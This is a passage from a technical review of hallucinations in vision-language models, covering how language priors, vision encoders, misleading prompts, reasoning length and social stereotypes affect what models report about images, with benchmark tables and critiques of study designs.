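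The choice of encoder also affects which errors a model makes. In *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put several encoders into the LLaVA-1.5 design. They paired accurate image descriptions with copies containing one error inserted by GPT-4o-mini, and counted a failure when the VLM gave the false copy the higher probability. Models with CLIP did better on whether an object was present, and models with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, did better on colours and actions. Models with an encoder trained to read text made fewer errors about text. The language model's preference for certain wordings would not produce this pattern across encoders, although it could affect the scores.

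### Larger backbones

If a VLM hallucinates because its language model is weak, a larger language model should help. An early test in *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had mixed results. It compared versions of the original LLaVA on POPE and on detailed captions of 100 pictures, using GPT-4 to identify the invented objects.

| Backbone size | POPE accuracy, popular objects | Captions with an invented object | Invented share of objects named |
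|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 65.1% | 82% | 25.3% |
| 13 billion | 70.8% | 79% | 23.8% |
| 33 billion | 72.4% | 82% | 21.8% |

In POPE, the hits and false alarms come from the same collection of pictures, so d′ is easier to interpret. The published accuracy and recall imply d′ values of 1.17, 1.37 and 1.42, so the larger backbones did discriminate better. The captions improved much less, and image resolution affected them more than backbone size did. In a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, raising the resolution from 112 to 336 pixels cut the share of captions with an invented object from 79 to 64 per cent, and the captions named slightly more of the real objects.

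The evidence on InstructBLIP conflicts. Zhai and colleagues found that its F1 score on popular objects rose from 77.0 to 82.6 per cent between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, while Ren and colleagues found a score of 78.4 per cent for both. The two groups may have used different decoding settings.

A much larger increase in backbone size made little difference to a later model, Qwen2-VL. It wrongly reported the object in 19 per cent of DASH pictures with a 7-billion-parameter backbone and 18 per cent with a 72-billion-parameter one, and its hit rate was 85 per cent with both. Size therefore matters less than the choice between Vicuna and Mistral, which are about the same size but were trained on different text.

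### Changing what the backbone learned from text

Vicuna and Mistral differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which property of a backbone matters. A more precise test is to take copies of one language model, train each one differently on text, and then build a VLM on each.

Karamcheti and colleagues built VLMs from Llama 2, which had learned only to predict text, and from Vicuna, the chat model derived from it. The VLMs did not differ significantly across 12 benchmarks, including POPE. The Vicuna version wrote longer answers and seemed more prone to hallucinate. In one example, it described a man as holding a knife that was not in the picture. The evidence that it hallucinates more is limited to a few examples, and longer answers have more room for errors.

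*LLaVA-MORE*, a 2025 comparison of backbones and encoders, reports the same POPE score, 85.1, for a similar pair of language models, Llama 3.1-8B and a version of it trained to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1.

The best evidence for inheritance comes from *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025). The researchers trained two copies each of three language models on the same questions and answers. For one copy of each model, they inserted a passage with relevant facts before the answer and scored the model only on the answer. This taught it to rely more on the passage than on its memory. They then gave both copies identical LLaVA training on images.

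The table compares ordinary tuning with the passage-based method on two measures. The first is accuracy on a text-only test where a supplied passage conflicts with the model's knowledge. The second, from the AMBER benchmark, is the share of objects mentioned in the VLM's image descriptions that are not in the image.

| Base model | Text test, accuracy | Invented share of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% → 75.1% | 9.3% → 7.3% |
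| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% → 72.3% | 9.1% → 8.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% → 71.0% | 8.5% → 7.2% |

A change made with text alone thus persisted through image training and reduced invented objects. The three base models ranked in the same order for improvement on text and on images, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The descriptions also covered slightly more of the real objects, so the reduction did not come simply from the models describing less.

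But the benefit was uneven. The F1 score on POPE rose by less than one point for each base model. The share of descriptions with at least one hallucination fell from 38.8 to 30.5 per cent for Llama 2, but rose from 39.8 to 47.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 and from 34.4 to 40.2 per cent for Qwen 2.5. The paper's table marks higher values of this measure as better, although lower values are better under AMBER's definition. The experiment changed a general tendency to rely on memory over supplied material, and did not test whether a particular association, such as that between tables and chairs, passes from the language model to the VLM.

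### Crossing backbones with encoders

Swapping a single component cannot show whether an encoder's effect depends on the backbone, so researchers have to test multiple encoders with multiple backbones. *LLaVA-MORE* does this with five encoders and two backbones, all trained with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. On POPE, SigLIP scored higher than CLIP with the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4 (86.4 vs. 85.9) but lower with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (86.1 vs. 86.8).

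Such small differences may be chance. All ten combinations scored between 84.0 and 86.8, and changing the captions used in the alignment stage moved the score by less than one point. But POPE may be too easy to show how much each component matters. The three LLaVA-NeXT models that differed widely on DASH pictures scored 87.6, 88.0 and 88.0 per cent on POPE.

A smaller experiment by Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *LeVLJEPA*, has tighter controls. Their three encoders had the same architecture, learned from the same image-caption pairs, and differed only in the training objective. One used CLIP's objective and another used SigLIP's. The third, LeVLJEPA, learned to predict a caption's vector from the image's vector and the image's vector from the caption's, without comparing mismatched pairs. Kuhn and colleagues froze both the encoders and the language models and trained only the connecting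 network. These are the POPE accuracies.

| Encoder objective | Llama-1B | Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.8% | 71.5% |
| SigLIP | 62.0% | 70.4% |
| LeVLJEPA | 66.9% | 75.0% |

A crossed table like this can be split into separate effects:

accuracy = overall mean + backbone effect + encoder effect + interaction

The overall mean is 68.6 per cent. Switching the language model from Llama to Qwen adds 7.4 points on average, and switching from the worst encoder to the best adds 4.8. The interaction, meaning what these two separate effects leave unexplained, is below one point for every pairing of language model and encoder, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. In these small models, both components affect the results, and their effects are roughly additive.

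Kuhn and colleagues did not measure the language models' faults before attaching the encoders, so Qwen's advantage could come from weaker priors or from better use of the visual tokens. The LLaVA-NeXT comparison also lacks this baseline measurement.

To close this gap, researchers could first describe scenes in words to three language models and record the probability each model assigned to several hundred objects missing from the descriptions. They would then combine each language model with each of three vision encoders, train all nine VLMs on identical image-text data, and test them on matched pictures with and without the objects.

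If the VLMs inherit their faults from their language models, each should hallucinate the objects that its language model predicted, whichever encoder it has. If the faults come from the vision encoder, VLMs that share an encoder should make the same mistakes. Errors common to all nine VLMs would point to the shared training data, though associations common to all three language models could also produce them.

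Karamcheti and colleagues' code trains a 7-billion-parameter VLM in under nine hours on eight A100 processors, so a single machine with eight A100s could train all nine VLMs in less than four days.

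## When the image overrides the language prior

An ordinary photograph is a poor test of grounding. Most dogs have four legs, so a VLM that counts the legs in a picture gives the same answer as one that relies on its prior. To tell the two apart, researchers use counterfactual images, in which one changed detail makes the usual answer wrong.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a test built from altered images of familiar things. For the animal pictures, an image generator drew common animals from the side and then added one leg to each. People checked the results and kept 91 images of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Other pictures include an Adidas logo with four stripes and a Sudoku grid with an extra row. Questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" are worded neutrally,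 so they do not suggest a wrong answer.

Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly but averaged 17.05 per cent accuracy on the altered pictures.

| Altered subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
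| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids with one odd cell | 22.4% |
| Chess positions with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% |

The optical illusions raise the average because they need only a yes or no answer, so guessing scores 50 per cent, and because about half of them are unaltered. Without them the average is 11.4 per cent. Parts of the test are also hard for people, who scored between about 45 and 96 per cent under a time limit.

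Across all the tasks, 75.7 per cent of answers were wrong in the way that prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern would suggest, and only 7 per cent were wrong in some other way. Removing or changing the background, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy to 38.1 per cent and cut the expected errors to 35.1 per cent, but other errors rose to 27 per cent. Only about half of the answers that no longer followed the expectation became right. The prior had therefore masked many counting mistakes, which supports the view that vision is also at fault.

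For leg counting, Vo and colleagues have evidence that the encoder is not the main problem. A linear classifier trained on the vision encoders' output reached 95.3 per cent accuracy, although it was trained specifically for this task and the VLMs were not. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that training two Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals raised their score on the VLMBias animals from zero to between 22 and 35 per cent. The gains on other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

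### Newer models

More recent scores come from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which uses 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Most of the counts were kept small to minimize errors caused by difficulty in counting. Sixteen models chose among four answers with reasoning switched off, and people answered the same questions after seeing each picture for a few seconds.

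| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | not given separately here | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | not given separately here | 62.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open-weight models on the altered pictures. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026. Its scores are not comparable with those on VLMBias, because VLMBias uses different pictures and mostly asks for a number.

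The usual count made up 77 per cent of the errors on altered pictures, compared with the third expected if the models had guessed evenly among the three wrong options. When the models had to supply the number themselves, the share was still 74 per cent.

Missing parts misled the models more than added ones. The models gave the usual count for 64 to 67 per cent of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36 per cent of those with a part added. Accuracy also fell as the true count rose, from 69 per cent for two parts to 20 per cent for seven or more. Accuracy on normal pictures did not fall in this way, because the prior supplies the right answer however many parts there are.

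Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of weakening the prior. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures had unrealistic counts. Increasing the model's attention to the relevant parts added 3.3 points, even though the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model and supplied the location of the parts. These gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

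### Where the expected answer comes from

A model that counts four legs on a five-legged dog may have learned the usual number from text, captioned pictures or both. Vo and colleagues found that adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" above the four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. They take this as a sign that knowledge from text affects the count. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names in the question with general words, such as "animal" for "parrot", and found almost no change. They infer that the knowledge cannot come from language alone.

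Neither result is conclusive. A model can recognise a parrot without being told what it is, and its language model can then supply the usual number of legs. Telling the model that the animal is a parrot would then make little difference, even if the number had been learned entirely from text.

For VLMBias, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or marks follows a regular pattern, then changed one cell. When models miscounted that cell, 56 per cent of their answers matched the pattern around it. The grids were new, so the models could not have learned the expected number from text and must have got it from the image. A general tendency to continue patterns might still come from the language model.

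### Colours, where the image usually wins

Models follow the image much more reliably when the conflict concerns colour than when it concerns counting. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman et al., 2026) tested five models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked for the colour of the object in the picture, the models were at most 7.3 percentage points less accurate than on normal pictures. When asked what colour the object usually is, with the recoloured one in view, they were right only 17.7 to 55.7 per cent of the time. In most of the errors, the models reported the colour in the picture when the question called for general knowledge, which is the opposite of the error they make in counting.

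To find out how the models settle such conflicts, Lietzow and colleagues ran each model twice on the blue strawberry, once with each question. They copied the output of one attention head from one run into the other and measured how far the answer moved:

restoration = (Δ after copying − Δ before) ÷ (Δ in the other run − Δ before)

Here Δ is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". Suppose Δ is 2 in the first run, which asks about strawberries in general, and −4 in the second, which asks about the picture. If copying a head's output from the second run into the first lowers Δ from 2 to −1, the restoration is −3 ÷ −6, or 0.5, because Δ has moved halfway from its value in the first run to its value in the second.

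Only 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of heads had a strong effect in either direction. When the researchers switched off the heads that helped to transfer the answer, 68 to 96 per cent of the answers based on general knowledge changed, but only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of those based on the image did. They conclude that VLMs follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to bring in stored knowledge.

The conclusion is well supported for the cases studied, but the researchers kept only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. The heads therefore supply knowledge when a question requires it, but whether they also cause a model to report four legs on a five-legged dog remains untested. The imbalance was also smaller when the researchers chose heads by changing the picture instead of the question. Switching those heads off changed up to 40.6 per cent of the answers based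 on the picture.

Colour and counting probably differ because colour is easier for a model to read from the image. A colour covers most of the strawberry, while counting legs requires the model to keep similar parts separate. The fall in accuracy at higher counts fits this explanation, as does Vankadaru and DuTell's finding that blurring a picture gives the prior more influence. However, the colour and counting tests used different models and pictures, so this is not a controlled comparison.

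### Four questions about one baseball photograph

HalluScope, the test by Khayatan and colleagues, uses unaltered photographs and asks about objects that one might expect to see. To choose a plausible absent object, the researchers calculate how strongly it is associated with each object in the scene, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) ÷ ( p(a) · p(b) ) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of pictures that contain both objects. If caps appear in 2 per cent of pictures, bats in 1 per cent and both together in 0.5 per cent, they appear together 25 times as often as chance would predict. The question is about the absent object with the highest total across the scene. One photograph of a baseball game contains a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a chair and a person, and its highest-scoring absent object is a baseball cap.

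| Question | Object | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" | present | yes |
| "Is a statue present in the image?" | absent, unrelated | no |
| "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" | absent, plausible | no |
| "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" | absent, assumed present | there is no cap |

The four models tested were mostly right about objects that were present and about unrelated objects, though Molmo-7B-D was right only 76.5 per cent of the time about unrelated objects in one of the two sets of pictures. For plausible but absent objects, accuracy was 8.4 to 38.4 percentage points below the average for the other two kinds. Khayatan and colleagues attribute the drop to learned associations, because the models could evidently recognise objects.

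A statue is also visually easier to rule out than a cap, because a batting helmet looks rather like a cap and nothing on a baseball field looks much like a statue. The object detector that the researchers used to label this photograph initially detected a cap, but a later check removed that label. Some of the drop may therefore reflect poor perception.

Qwen2-VL-7B had the smallest drop, but the researchers had also used Qwen2-VL to label doubtful objects as present or absent. If Qwen2-VL mistakenly identified an absent object as present, the labels could contain the same mistake, and the test would not count it as an error.

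Accuracy fell further when the question assumed the absent object was there, to between 36 and 87 points below the average for present and unrelated objects. This effect comes from the prompt. The question about the logo implies that the batter is wearing a cap, so a model can answer as if the cap were there without having inherited any association between baseball and caps.

### What HalluVL-DPO changes

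Khayatan and colleagues also trained models to reject such assumptions. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, is a form of direct preference optimisation in which the preferred answer fits the picture and the other does not. It adjusts small added sets of weights in the language model to lower

loss = −w · log σ( β (r₁ − r₂) )

Here r₁ is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer since training began, r₂ is the change for the wrong one, and β is 0.1. The weight w is 3 when the answers clearly disagree about what is in the picture and 1 when they are near-paraphrases. Both changes are initially zero, so the loss starts at 0.69w and falls as r₁ rises relative to r₂.

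The table compares the models before and after training. CP-Bench is a separate set of questions that assume an object is present, correctly in only some cases.

| Correct responses | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HalluScope, false assumption | 5.9% → 84.7% | 58.0% → 82.8% |
| HalluScope, plausible absent object | 58.5% → 81.3% | 85.3% → 84.8% |
| HalluScope, present object | 94.9% → 84.3% | 93.3% → 92.0% |
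| CP-Bench, false assumption | 0.5% → 73.5% | 19.2% → 75.0% |
| CP-Bench, true assumption | 100% → 72.4% | 88.0% → 69.6% |

After the training, LLaVA did better on plausible absent objects almost entirely because it answered yes less often, whether the object was present or absent. Its ability to tell present objects from plausible absent ones barely improved. Its d′, the measure of discrimination used above for the DASH pictures, rose only from 1.85 to 1.90.

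The training did teach the model to check assumptions. Before it, LLaVA accepted nearly every assumption in CP-Bench, true or false. Afterwards it judged roughly 73 per cent of each kind correctly, which means it wrongly rejected more than a quarter of the true ones. Since the training did not change the vision encoder, the original model must already have received enough visual information to reject many of the false assumptions it had accepted.

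### Misleading text and prior knowledge set against each other

In HalluScope's last question, the prompt and the prior both favour the cap, so a wrong answer could come from either. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the picture, the text and prior knowledge each point to a different answer. In one item, the picture shows a drone with eight propellers, the text states that there are six, and drones usually have four. The model must choose 4, 6 or 8. The test has 300 such items, each used twice, once with the numbers in the picture and the text swapped.

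| Model | Followed the picture | Followed the text | Followed prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |

From the smallest to the largest Qwen3-VL model, answers that followed the misleading text fell by five-sixths, while answers that followed prior knowledge fell by less than a third. Across the 11 models tested, 18 to 52 per cent of answers followed prior knowledge, and in every model more answers followed prior knowledge than misleading text.

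The test probably overstates how much models rely on prior knowledge. In the conflict questions, the answer from prior knowledge was always option A, so a model that tends to choose the first option would appear to rely on the prior. A model that cannot count the propellers must still pick one of the three answers, and the usual number is a natural guess. Lu and colleagues checked beforehand that each model could answer a normal version of the item, but in that version the picture, the text and the prior all agreed, so a model could pass without counting.

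HalluScope's result is compatible with the previous one, even though its largest drop came from the prompt. The language prior supports the assumption that there is a cap at a baseball game, whereas only the text supports six propellers on a drone. In HalluScope too, newer models resisted misleading text better. Qwen2-VL rejected 58 per cent of the false assumptions, Qwen2.5-VL 64 per cent and Qwen3-VL 82 per cent.

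The effect of model size on priors is less clear. In CounterCount, larger models did better on altered pictures in every open-weight family except Gemma 3. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL tended to do worse than smaller ones on VLMBias. A larger model may perceive images more accurately, but it also has a stronger prior about details such as the number of stripes on an Adidas logo.

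### Rejecting the wrong alternative

Fang and colleagues, whose beach scene with women playing soccer appeared earlier, measure the strength of the prior as

prior score = P(text-only answer) ÷ [ P(text-only answer) + P(correct answer) ]

Both probabilities come from the VLM without the image. For the sentence about the women, suppose the model gives "volleyball" a probability of 0.60 and the correct word, "soccer", 0.02. The prior score is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.02), or about 0.97.

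They then divide the task into four stages. Simple questions test the first three, and the fourth is the word the model chooses. The table gives averages for four models on sentences that each model had completed wrongly without the image.

| Stage | Example | Kept the wrong word | Corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the evidence | "Is soccer being played in the image?" | 81.8% | 91.6% |
| Identify the relationship | "Are the women playing soccer?" | 83.6% | 94.3% |
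| Reject the misleading alternative | "Are the women playing volleyball?" | 24.1% | 57.8% |

The gaps between the two groups are 9.8, 10.7 and 33.7 points. A constant tendency to answer yes would affect both groups, so it cannot explain why the third gap is so much larger. But the third question is close to the original task. A model that fills the blank with "volleyball" could be expected to agree that the women are playing volleyball, so the large gap is partly the same error measured again. Models that chose the right word often failed to reject the alternative, so rejecting it is not strictly necessary for choosing correctly.

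A strong prior had only a small effect once a model had passed the first three stages. Five models then chose the right word 92.6 to 98.3 per cent of the time when the prior score was below 0.99, and 89.9 to 95.6 per cent of the time when it was higher. Accuracy fell in all five, by 1.8 to 7.8 points, but some of the groups had fewer than 60 cases.

Fang and colleagues also weakened the prior by rewording sentences without changing what they described. For example, they replaced "holding up to" with "holding in front of" in a sentence about a woman holding a mushroom up to a girl. Such changes could alter the final word even when the answers at the first three stages stayed the same. The researchers selected these examples to show that this can happen, so the examples do not indicate how often it does.

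### Attention heads that copy the prompt

A model can also take a wrong answer directly from the prompt. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, asked models to describe four waterlilies in a picture that had three. The models often corrected the prompt's count when there were few objects, but repeated it more often as the number of objects grew. The picture again had more influence when it was easier to read.

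In each of three VLMs, Rudman and colleagues found a small set of attention heads involved in copying the prompt. Switching off these heads reduced these errors by at least 40 per cent without further training, and the models more often gave the number in the picture. This result is stronger evidence that the heads help cause the errors than a correlation between attention and errors would be. The heads worked differently in different models, so a correction designed for one may not suit another.

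Outdated information in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Prior Directions*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four models a screenshot, asked where a button or other item was, and added a note to the prompt giving an outdated location. Depending on the model and the wording, the note turned a right answer into a wrong one in 4.1 to 33.5 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 per cent for an irrelevant note. Between 69 and 99 per cent of the new errors gave the outdated location.

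Gong and colleagues reversed such errors in 60 of 66 cases by editing the model's internal state. This shows that the model could still reach the right answer, but the edit is not a practical remedy because it requires a second run on the same screenshot with an irrelevant note.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps could improve grounding if they lead the model to examine the picture in more detail. They could also weaken it, because each new step depends on a growing amount of earlier text that may already contain a mistake.

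Reasoning can raise or lower accuracy. When Alzahrani and colleagues switched on reasoning in four models, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) reports a much larger drop on questions that assume a plausible but absent object is present. With reasoning on, the average accuracy of five models fell from 60.9 to 40.2 per cent. The models tended to carry the false assumption forward and treat weak visual evidence as support for it. The neutral questions in CounterCount contain no false assumption.

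The length of the reasoning is a less reliable guide. On VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. In *From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026), a test of spatial and functional understanding, reasoning was 1.12 to 1.41 times as long as average on questions that models got right without reasoning but wrong with it. Harder questions may prompt longer reasoning, though, so neither pattern proves that the extra steps caused the errors.

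Changing the picture partway through is a more direct test. *GeoReason* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which removing the image midway lowered accuracy on a set of hard visual mathematics problems only from 43.1 to 40.9 per cent. The models might have stopped using the picture by then, or already written down everything they needed from it.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) rules out the harmless explanation by replacing the image with a different one, so that the model's earlier notes no longer apply. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8 per cent on questions testing whether it had registered the new image when none of its earlier reasoning was kept, but only 34.1 per cent when all of it was kept. Adding a phrase such as "Wait, let me look at the image again" to the reasoning made little difference, whereas an explicit prompt from outside restored the model's use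 of the image. A model's statement that it will look again is therefore poor evidence that it has done so.

Reasoning works better when its steps are tied to the picture. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learned to mark the image regions it was reasoning about. It did much better at counting and spatial questions than both the original model and a version trained to reason without marking regions. Part of its lead over the latter may be due to training problems, because that version's responses became steadily shorter as training went on.

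Tools that crop and enlarge the image also let a model look at it again. On VLMBias, o4-mini's accuracy rose steadily with the time it spent using them. But it used them on only 29.7 per cent of questions, and access to them raised its overall score by just 1.9 points, to 25.1 per cent.

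## Whether social stereotypes carry over

When a VLM miscounts the legs of a five-legged dog, the correct answer is visible in the photograph, but a photograph of a woman in an office usually doesn't show what her job is. If the VLM answers that she is the assistant, it is relying on something it has learned about women and offices, which may have come from text, captioned images or both.

### One office and two faces

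Suppose a researcher shows a VLM two pictures of a person in an office, identical except that the face is a man's in one and a woman's in the other. The researcher asks, "Is this person the manager or the assistant?" The VLM gives "manager" a probability of 0.70 for the man and 0.45 for the woman, a gap of 25 percentage points. The remaining probability in each case goes to "assistant".

The written answers would be "manager" and "assistant". If the probabilities were 0.80 and 0.55, the gap would be the same, but the model would answer "manager" both times. A test that recorded only the answers would then find no bias. A single pair is also weak evidence, because two faces differ in expression and apparent age as well as gender. Researchers need to test many pairs and swap the order of the two options.

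To find the source of the gap, the researcher can describe the same scene in words and ask earlier versions of the model the same question. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | Input | "Manager", man | "Manager", woman | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before safety training | text | 0.68 | 0.46 | 22 points |
| Language model after safety training | text | 0.56 | 0.52 | 4 points |
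| VLM | text | 0.56 | 0.52 | 4 points |
| VLM | image | 0.70 | 0.45 | 25 points |

These results would suggest that safety training had suppressed a stereotype in text and that the image brought it back. If the first row also showed a gap of only 4 points, image-text training would probably have added the stereotype. If all four rows showed gaps of about 22 points, the VLM would have inherited it. Published comparisons are less complete than this table.

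### Text-only answers before and after image training

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured how strongly models link personality traits with speakers of African American English. They put a tweet in that dialect into a prompt such as "He says '…'. He is", did the same with a version in Standard American English, and compared the probabilities of each trait t as the next word:

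score(t) = average of log [ p(t | African American English) ÷ p(t | Standard American English) ]

If a trait has a probability of 0.02 after the first version and 0.01 after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or 0.69. Llama 3 8B linked both the most and the least favourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B showed much the same pattern when given only text.

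The design of the model made this inheritance almost certain. Meta added vision to Llama 3.1 by training new layers and left the language model's weights unchanged. Without an image, the new layers have no effect, so a text-only prompt runs essentially the original language model. The result is weak evidence about VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5, whose developers also tuned the language model.

Barnhart and colleagues then paired the Standard American English text with photographs of Black and white people. The pattern reversed, and the model now linked the most and least favourable traits with white people. However, the comparison switched from text to images and also made race explicit, whereas dialect only hints at it. Text that named the group would be a closer match for the photographs, and language models already responded differently to named groups than to dialect. The experiment also covered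 only one VLM, and the researchers did not match the faces for age.

A second comparison comes from Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*. They asked models to write a story about an imaginary person and scored from 0 to 100 how much the character's job, education and other traits depended on the user's gender. The text-only Qwen2.5-7B, told the user's gender in a sentence such as "Hi! I'm a woman", scored 21.4. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given a photograph of the user, scored 27.3.

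Hirota and colleagues suggest that photographs may trigger stereotypes more effectively than words do, or that image training may have strengthened the stereotypes. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the model and the cue. Giving Qwen2.5-VL the written sentence would have separated them. The score also doesn't measure the direction of bias, so two models could have similar totals but different stereotypes.

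Their results for other models suggest that training done after the language model is built matters a good deal. InternVL3-8B, which different developers built on the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 40.3. The two VLMs differ by 13 points, but they also have different encoders, so the gap can't be attributed to the image-text data alone.

### Stereotypes that return with a picture

Developers train chat models to avoid stereotyped answers, and much of that training uses text. In *Edu-MMBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that images bypass this training. They generated pictures of fictional students with DALL-E 3, had VLMs assess the students, and compared GPT-4o's responses to the pictures with its responses to written descriptions.

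In the association test, the model sorts a student into categories and gives its confidence. The index compares stereotyped pairings with reversed ones. In the selection test, the model either recommends one of two equally qualified students who differ in one attribute, or declines to choose. Both tests give an index from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The table shows each index's distance from 0.5, so its values range from 0 to 0.5.

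| Attribute | Association, text | Association, image | Selection, text | Selection, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Social class | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobby | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

None of the text results differs significantly from neutral, but the results with images do for race, class and health. If GPT-4o never declined, a selection score of 0.187 would mean that it recommended the favoured student 69 per cent of the time.

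The two conditions may not have carried the same information, because a picture can only suggest some things that a description can state, such as a student's low income. Li and colleagues' prompts for DALL-E convey class through clothing and background, health through "subtle visual cues" and hobbies through posture and accessories. One prompt for a low-income student asks for simple, neat clothes and perhaps a book in her hand. The picture also shows how tidy, tired or studious she looks, any of which could affect a recommendation. Li and colleagues don't give the wording of the written descriptions, so readers can't check how closely they matched the pictures.

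Refusals could also produce much of the difference in the selection test, because each refusal counts as a neutral 0.5. The score is therefore

distance from neutral = share of questions answered × |share of answers favouring one group − 0.5|

Suppose GPT-4o favours one group in 90 per cent of the cases it answers. If it declines 97 per cent of the written cases, its text score is 0.03 × 0.4, or 0.012. If it declines half of the pictured cases, its image score is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. These scores are close to the ones for race, even though the preference is the same in both conditions. The association test results are harder to explain by refusals, because the test's prompt requires a choice.

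Even a real difference would not show that a suppressed stereotype had returned. Showing that would require testing a version of GPT-4o from before its safety training, which only OpenAI could do. Some of the preferences also look new, since most of the ten models in the wider study favoured students from poorer backgrounds, the opposite of the familiar prejudice.

Other evidence does suggest that safety training responds to the explicit mention of a group. Hirota and colleagues note that when a persona such as a Black woman was described in words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often began with a disclaimer such as "I'd describe a cardinal the same way anyone would", but it did not when the persona came from a photograph. Text can also reveal a group indirectly. In Barnhart and colleagues' experiments, training on human preferences changed the traits linked with named groups more readily than those linked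 with dialect. Safety training may therefore be less effective on images because they indicate a group implicitly, in which case it might also be less effective when a text prompt contains only a first name or a dialect.

### What images and captions add

CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, is a useful test of whether image-text training can create stereotypes, because it learned from images and captions without a pretrained language model. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested two CLIP models and BLIP-2, another model that matches images with text. For each portrait, they compared the similarity of its vector to positive and negative words:

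effect = (mean similarity to positive words − mean similarity to negative words) ÷ standard deviation of the similarities

If the two means are 0.22 and 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.02, the effect is −1. After Ghate and colleagues standardised the results, Black women averaged −1.43, Black men −1.31, white men 0.44, white women 0.45 and Asian women 1.21. These figures show each group's position relative to the others, not absolute levels of hostility.

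Ghate and colleagues then tested whether these associations affected searches, for instance by having the model retrieve the 500 words that best matched each portrait. Across 114 analyses, the correlation between the associations and the search results averaged 0.83. Some of this correlation comes from the method, since the search ranks items by the same similarities used to measure the associations. They acknowledge that the correlation does not show where the bias comes from. They also cite earlier work on 131 CLIP models, in which the choice of training data predicted bias better than architecture or size.

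CLIP's associations therefore probably come from its image-text data. It is less certain whether they reach a VLM's answers. LLaVA does not receive the whole-image vector that Ghate and colleagues tested. Even if the vectors it does receive carry these associations, its language model may make little use of them.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) looks at what happens inside the backbone. The researchers generated pictures of people at work whose faces were hidden or missing, 60 for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. When four VLMs described what the person was doing, they mostly used neutral wording, though a LLaVA model often referred to a man. The researchers then asked the models to guess whether the person was male or female.

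| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Female" answers, range over four VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 0% |
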